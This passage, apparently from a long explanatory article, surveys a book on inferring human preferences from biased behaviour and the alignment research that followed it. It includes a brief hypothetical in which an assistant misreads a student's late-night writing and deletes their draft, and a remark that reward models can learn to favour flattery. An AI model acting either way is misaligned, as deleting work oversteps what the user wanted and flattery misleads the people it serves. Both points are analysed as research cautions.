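With two days left, the optimal model gives a probability of 0.005 that the person will do the work at the last minute. Someone who wanted the reward would have worked on the first day, and someone choosing by coin flip would have only a 1 in 256 chance of waiting eight times in a row. The remaining explanation is that the reward is 0.5, which isn't worth the effort. The model that allows discounting gives about 0.2, which is closer to what most people would say about a colleague who hasn't started yet. It isn't higher because the person may still be an optimal agent who doesn't care about the reward,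 or may discount too steeply to work even on the last day, as happens with a reward of 4 at *k* = 4.

Then the person does the work. Nearly all of the optimal model's estimates have to change, and they now imply that the person values the reward highly but chooses almost at random. In the discounting model, the estimated value of the reward rises, while the estimated noise in the person's choices hardly changes.

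These figures depend on the prior. Four of the five values of *k* are above zero, so the prior assigns an 80 percent probability to the person being a discounter, and it includes only Naive discounters. That probability may be too high. Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, estimated that a little over 40 percent of the students they studied showed present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards. This supports including agents with and without present bias, but suggests putting more weight on *k* = 0.

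People also put off work for other reasons. *Procrastination in Rational Agents* (Zhang and Ma, 2019) lists perfectionism and time pressure among the causes that earlier models ignored. In *The Dynamic Nature of Procrastination*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave 611 people a week-long reading task to study the surge of work before a deadline. They describe the mechanisms behind this surge as poorly understood. The book's program can explain lateness only by discounting, noise or indifference, so it will wrongly attribute a perfectionist's delays to one of these.

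### Other biases, other mistakes

Time inconsistency is only one way the optimal model can fail. According to Kumar's summary, the 2015 companion paper *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* applies the same method to several kinds of limited planner and finds that assuming optimality can cause arbitrarily large errors.

In one of its examples, which also appears in slides by Evans and colleagues, John chooses between a tall, spectacular peak and a short one. The tall peak carries a small risk of disaster, and he climbs it anyway. If John weighs risks exactly, then the greater the risk, the more he must love the view. But John may plan by imagining only a handful of hikes. If he imagines ten and the risk is 1 percent, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of them ends badly, in which case he sets off without having considered the danger. An observer who allows for this can explain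 his choice without assuming he loves the view so much.

The book has a similar example with a myopic agent and a two-armed bandit. One arm always gives chocolate. The other gives either champagne every time, worth 20 to the agent, or nothing every time, and the agent puts the chance of champagne at 0.3. The task is to infer how much the agent likes chocolate, given that it chooses chocolate on the first trial.

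Let chocolate be worth *c*, less than champagne, with *n* trials left. Sticking with chocolate yields *cn*. Trying the other arm yields 20*n* if it gives champagne, and otherwise one wasted trial followed by *n* − 1 chocolates. An optimal agent therefore declines to explore only if

```
cn > 0.3 × 20n + 0.7 × c(n - 1)

c > 6n / (0.3n + 0.7)
```

The threshold is 9.2 with two trials left and 15.9 with nine, because information is more valuable when there are more trials left to use it. The model that assumes an optimal agent therefore infers a stronger liking for chocolate as the horizon grows. But a Reward-myopic agent that looks one step ahead picks chocolate whenever *c* is above 6, however many trials remain. The joint model, which allows for such agents, can attribute the choice to short-sightedness, so its estimate of *c* rises much less. An observer can't tell from this single choice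 which explanation is right, so it is sensible that the joint model remains uncertain.

### Comparing the model with people

Inferred preferences are hard to check because nobody can look up their true values, so in their 2015 study, Evans and colleagues compared their model's inferences with those of human judges. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them maps much like Bob's, with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and a doughnut chain.

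In the largest experiment, 120 subjects saw either the Naive route or the Sophisticated one. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had already seen two episodes that suggested it preferred the vegetarian café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For the Naive route, the explanations were that the doughnuts had tempted the agent, that it wanted variety, that it preferred doughnuts, or that the café was too far. Temptation got the highest average rating, though the earlier episodes had made a plain preference for doughnuts less plausible. For the Sophisticated route, subjects rated avoiding temptation higher than a wish for variety, a liking for walks or a wish to try the noodle shop. The explanations came from the most common answers in a pilot study, so temptation wasn't simply the researchers' own suggestion.

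The next experiment removed this help, so subjects had no evidence about the agent's tastes and no assurance that it knew which places were open. Each subject saw a single episode, either the Naive route (31 subjects) or the Sophisticated one (40), and wrote their own explanation. One subject wrote of the agent that went to the farther doughnut shop, "He did not know there was a closer location." In the Sophisticated episode, the noodle shop was closed, and some subjects supposed that the agent had gone there first by mistake.

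The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and other. Both the subjects and the model favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation. The model does so because even a Naive or Sophisticated agent takes these routes only if its utilities fall in a narrow range, as in Bob's case, while an agent that doesn't know about a shop can take them without meeting that condition. Evans and colleagues also report that people and the model agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations, but this is a weak test because there were only four categories, one of them "other".

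In the last experiment, fifty subjects judged preferences directly. They saw the same agent eat at the doughnut chain twice and at the vegetarian café once, taking the Sophisticated detour to reach the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, even though it ate there less often, because the detour looks like an effort to avoid temptation and the doughnut visits look like giving in to it. Among the subjects, 54 percent chose the café.

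The majority that Evans and colleagues report is 27 people out of 50. Their 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points already includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, 7 points is about one standard error, and the interval should be about twice as wide. The similarity between 54 percent and 0.59 is also less impressive than it looks, because 54 percent is a share of people, while 0.59 is a degree of confidence. If all 50 subjects had reasoned like the model and named the likelier preference, all 50 would have chosen the café. The result does count against the idea that people generally equate the most frequent choice with the favourite, since about half of the subjects didn't.

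Other psychological work supports the general picture. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* reports experiments in which a model that infers preferences from choices predicted people's judgements. Participants in the experiments didn't expect decision makers to maximise utility perfectly.

Agreement with human judges is good evidence that a model captures how people interpret each other, but much weaker evidence that those interpretations are correct. The agents in the experiments were only paths on a map, so they had no real preferences to check the judgements against. If people are too quick to see temptation in others, a model that matches them will make the same mistake. According to Kumar, the authors assumed that humans provide a "gold standard" for simple, everyday situations. That seems reasonable for a trip to a doughnut shop, but the authors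 hoped to help with decisions that people find hard, where human judges are less reliable. They name alternatives to human judgement as a priority for further work. The project's original proposal included a more direct test, running the algorithms on real-world data and comparing the results with people's own judgements of what they prefer.

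## Criticism, teaching use and later work, 2017 to 2026

In February 2017, at about the time the finished book appeared, Evans and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt wrote a critique of inverse reinforcement learning, the method the book teaches. In their blog post, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they ask what happens when the true process behind someone's behaviour isn't among the models an observer considers. They still call the method promising and link to the book as a tutorial. But they worry that a model can predict a person's actions well and still be wrong about the person's values, because observers can check predicted actions against data but can't observe values directly.

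### When the observer has the wrong model

An observer can misread a person's values by misjudging what that person is able to do. If someone can't take an action but the observer thinks they can, the observer may conclude that they care a lot about avoiding it. Video makes inferring values harder, because an algorithm must first work out what the actions were. Steinhardt and Evans imagine footage of a pilot who hits back by reflex when attacked. The blow isn't obviously evidence about his values, but whoever writes the software that labels actions must decide in advance whether to treat it as such.

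Observers can also misjudge what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. The book's POMDP agents can have false beliefs, so they can model this case. But they don't forget things, so an observer who uses them to model someone who keeps forgetting their password might infer that the person intends to keep resetting it. Steinhardt and Evans also reuse the book's procrastination example.

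Long-term plans cause a different problem, partly to do with data. A website may record a student reading course notes for months but not the exam or internship that the reading led to. Snapshots of many people are more common than long records of one person, and they hide individual changes. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points, 2 percent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 percent may have switched to her and 4 percent away.

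Even a complete record of a person's actions can favour the wrong explanation. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a dull task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull tasks predicts 99 of the 100 actions. A model with the right goal, and a perfect account of how the work leads to it, predicts all 100. But if that account contains two small mistakes, the model predicts only 98, fewer than the model with the wrong goal.

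Scoring the models by the probabilities they assign doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose the enjoyment model assigns a dull day a probability of 0.99 every time, which leaves 0.01 for what happens on day 100. A model with the right goal that assigns the same probability to every actual action scores better only if that probability is above about 0.946.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that people work toward a goal in recognisable ways, so a model that understands the goal should predict the details better. They find this reasonable but point to language modelling, where models that treated text more or less as a string of words long predicted it better than models based on grammatical trees, despite the linguistic case for trees.

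The enjoyment model fails once circumstances change. If a short cut to the goal opens up on day 50, the model predicts that the person will ignore it. Testing models of people in new situations could catch such errors, but Steinhardt and Evans give an example where it doesn't help. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. The theory that he values smoking therefore predicts his behaviour well across many hypothetical situations. Steinhardt and Evans still think that an AI system assisting Bob shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. The book's smoker, Fred, at least tries to quit, which is evidence about what he wants, but Bob gives no such evidence. One possible solution is to rely on the choices people make after long reflection or expert advice, though nobody had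 turned this into a safe and practical algorithm.

### Separating values from biases

The book handles biased behaviour by inferring the biases and the values together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't determine both. Armstrong and Evans both worked at FHI, where Mindermann did his part of the research. Paul Christiano made an earlier version of the objection in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*.

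Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. Now suppose Tom always goes to the Italian restaurant, and an observer knows this for certain. Here are three explanations:

| Tom's planner | Reward for Italian | Reward for French |
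|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Picks Italian whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

All three predict Tom's behaviour perfectly, so watching him have more dinners won't help. Seeing him in new cities won't help either, because a planner that ignores rewards can include a complete list of what he does everywhere. The ambiguity that Ng and Russell found is milder, since watching an optimal agent in enough environments can resolve the part that matters.

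The same construction works for any person and any reward function. Building on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that whatever a machine does for a person, some reward function that fits everything the machine has seen would make its regret at least half the maximum possible. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible result.

When several explanations fit, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Let B be the shortest program that reproduces everything a person does. Running any correct planner on its reward function also reproduces what they do, so the planner and reward function together can't be much shorter than B. But some absurd pairs are hardly any longer than B. For example, the reward function can run B and give one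 point for doing whatever B does, while the planner chooses the action with the most points. This pair adds only a few lines to B, and it implies that the person wanted to make every mistake they made.

Reversing an explanation also makes it longer by only about two minus signs. If Tom's behavior fits a sensible account in which he pursues some reward, it also fits one in which he pursues the opposite reward with a planner that flips the reward's sign. An observer who relied on simplicity would think it about as likely that Tom wants the worst meal in town as the best. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

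Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about what is rational. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument doesn't need it, since the reversed account is enough to show that a preference for simplicity won't single out the sensible one. The argument does assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible account is one character long.

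Looking inside the agent may not help. In a more popular version of the argument, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a button called X, and then switches to another. We can't tell from the agent's full algorithm whether X represents coercive brain surgery, release from tiresome social obligations, or a change in what the agent enjoys.

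An appendix to the paper gives a more hopeful example. Alice has a strong poker hand against Bob and calls. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and infer from his confident play that his hand is better. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she probably wants the money. This inference only works if we know which part of the program represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

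When the post appeared again on LessWrong, a commenter objected that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seems to rule out the reversed reward. Armstrong replied that any particular wrong explanation is easy to rule out, but that there are so many of them that ruling them all out amounts to writing the right answer by hand. The objection also depends on assuming that people mostly do what they want. That is very reasonable, but it is an assumption about the planner, and behaviour alone can't establish it.

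Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose looking for a minimal set.

The book's own models allow several explanations of the same behaviour. Reversing the sign of both alpha and the utilities leaves every softmax probability unchanged, so an agent with both signs reversed would fit the procrastinator's behaviour as well as a normal one. The program's prior excludes this agent because it allows only positive values of alpha. The book also treats the discount constant *k* as a bias and the undiscounted utilities as what the person really wants, but someone else could describe the same behaviour as a sincere preference for the present.

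The post *Future directions for ambitious value learning* cites the book and its two companion papers as ways to infer utilities from an exactly known model of human mistakes. According to the post, any specific model of these mistakes will be wrong, but the result may still be good if the model isn't too wrong.

### Learning the biases from data

Researchers can also have a machine learn how people plan instead of specifying their biases by hand. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, partly because of the risk of assuming the wrong bias. They imagine a student who underestimates how long a paper will take and has to write through the night. An assistant that attributes the late night to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student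 can write it again.

The experiment used simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The six types of agent were optimal, Naive, Sophisticated, myopic, overconfident and underconfident. Each type came with and without softmax noise, making twelve variants. The learner was a neural network whose structure imitates the calculations of an MDP planner, but it learns the details from examples.

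Shah and colleagues tried two versions. In one, the network learned how the agent plans from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, which had no known rewards, the network first learned to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted its planner and its reward estimates to fit 8,000 examples. The score is the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner collects when it uses the inferred rewards.

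| Agent | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes softmax | Network, learns from known rewards | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 96.1 |
| Optimal with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

Learning beat both fixed assumptions on average. The version without known rewards also did well, averaging 85.0 or 86.4 percent depending on how the researchers trained it. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning is small compared with what the network loses by planning approximately. They base this on results for the optimal agent, where an exact planner scored 98.1 percent and the learned planners scored about 87 percent.

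Their appendix, where the table's figures come from, is more favourable to learning. The exact planner does best on agents without noise, including biased ones, because those agents usually still reach the best square. But it does very badly on some noisy agents, and its average is well below that of the learned planners. For noisy Naive agents, learning also does much better than assuming softmax noise.

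When the researchers gave the network no known rewards and did not first teach it to imitate an optimal agent, its average score fell to −3.9 or 2.6 percent, again depending on the training method. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since the network now had almost no basis for telling a reward from a penalty. The successful versions needed either some known rewards or the assumption that agents plan fairly well. They also assumed that an agent has the same biases in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and real people may be much less consistent.

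Biases can even help an observer who knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can go for either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole regardless of which reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that the person is an optimist can tell which reward is larger.

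### Agents that plan a little at a time

The book's Reward-myopic agent is a poor model of someone pursuing a single distant goal. If the only reward is a gem twenty steps away and the agent looks five steps ahead, every action seems equally good. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) has a better model for this situation. Its agent searches for a plan until it uses up a randomly drawn search budget, then heads for the most promising place it has found. It plans again when the partial plan ends or something unexpected happens.

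In one of their mazes, each key can be used only once. An agent trying to reach the blue gem uses its only key on the nearest door and gets stuck, because it needed to collect two other keys first. A person watching can usually tell that it was trying to reach the blue gem. The program can also infer this, because a short-sighted search for that gem would produce the same mistake.

As in the book, the agents are probabilistic programs, but they are written in Gen, a newer language that gives the programmer more control over inference. The observer's program keeps a set of guesses about the agent's goal and current plan. It extends a guess only when the agent goes beyond the planned steps, and drops guesses that fit badly. This avoids computing a complete policy for every possible goal, which makes the book's approach slow in larger worlds. In the maze, the method took 0.86 seconds per step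 on average, while a standard softmax method took 154 seconds and never did better than chance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to judge the agent's goal in ten episodes. The judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new model's and 0.51 with a softmax model's, even though the softmax model was given the agent's paths in advance. The softmax model did badly when agents turned back, because it treats backtracking as a fairly likely random slip, while the new model treats it as a sign that the agent has changed its plan. This was a small pilot, so the exact correlations don't mean much, though the gap is large.

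A further test used 30 episodes of behaviour from each of five human subjects. Three quarters of the way through an episode, the model's best guess was right 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent in a game of spelling words with blocks. The subjects' goals were known, so researchers could check the guesses directly, which wasn't possible in the book's experiments with human judges. But the model only had to choose from three goals in the maze and five in the word game, a much less open-ended problem than inferring what someone wants from life.

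### Human comparisons and language models

Developers of language models now infer preferences on a far larger scale than any of this research. A common method is to show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a second model to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices. The usual formula is

```
P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))
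```

This formula is the book's softmax rule for two options, with alpha set to 1. Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper. If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time, and with a two-point lead, 88 percent. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate scoring model, uses the same formula. Training on mathematics or code whose answers a computer can check doesn't need the formula, because there is no human choice to explain.

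The formula allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. If raters tend to prefer answers that flatter them, flattery gets a higher score, and collecting more comparisons makes the score more precise without removing the bias. A developer could model the raters' biases, as the book does for Bob and Fred, but would have to decide which of the raters' preferences count as biases.

Language models might also help write models of agents. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction* describes a system that drafts POMDPs, and a similar system could propose quirks of human decision making, so that researchers wouldn't have to think of them all. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would remain, because a model that includes a quirk can fit people's behaviour without showing that the quirk is a mistake.

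### Teaching and upkeep

In AI safety teaching, the book is linked from two posts in *Value Learning*, a sequence that Rohin Shah assembled on the Alignment Forum from late 2018. One is the critique by Steinhardt and Evans, and the other is *Future directions for ambitious value learning*. Both come after the critiques by Christiano and Armstrong, so someone who reads the sequence in order meets those objections first. A reading group at Cambridge University's engineering department discussed these posts in February 2019, according to Garriga Alonso's announcement, *Ambitious Value Learning* (2019). StampyAI, a project that answers questions about AI safety, also includes the book's text in a dataset of alignment writing.

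The other community teaches probabilistic programming and cognitive science. MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines recommends the book on its *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* page as a way to build richer models of human planning that include biases. The *Resources* page for a 2021 University of Waterloo course lists it under applications. Both pages suggest the book as further reading, and neither shows that students had to work through it.

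WebPPL, the book's programming language, is still used in teaching. In autumn 2025, Tenenbaum's class on computational cognitive science covered inverse planning and introduced WebPPL in two problem sets, according to MIT's *Course Syllabus* (2025). The syllabus doesn't mention the book. For a later project, students could choose WebPPL, Gen or one of several other tools.

WebPPL is no longer actively maintained. According to GitPedia's June 2026 copy of the book's documentation, the maintainers have frozen the 2019 version because keeping the book's examples working matters more to them than adding new features. They also store copies of all the outside code and fonts that the site needs, so it won't break if another site disappears. Rebuilding the WebPPL file will probably require an old version of Node, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser.

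Most of this repair work seems to be recent. In July 2025, a GitHub listing showed that a repository with the book's title was last updated in September 2019. By June 2026, the documentation described a setup that rebuilds the site and checks its internal links after each change. It doesn't mention automatic tests of the code examples, so a reader may still be the first to notice if one breaks.
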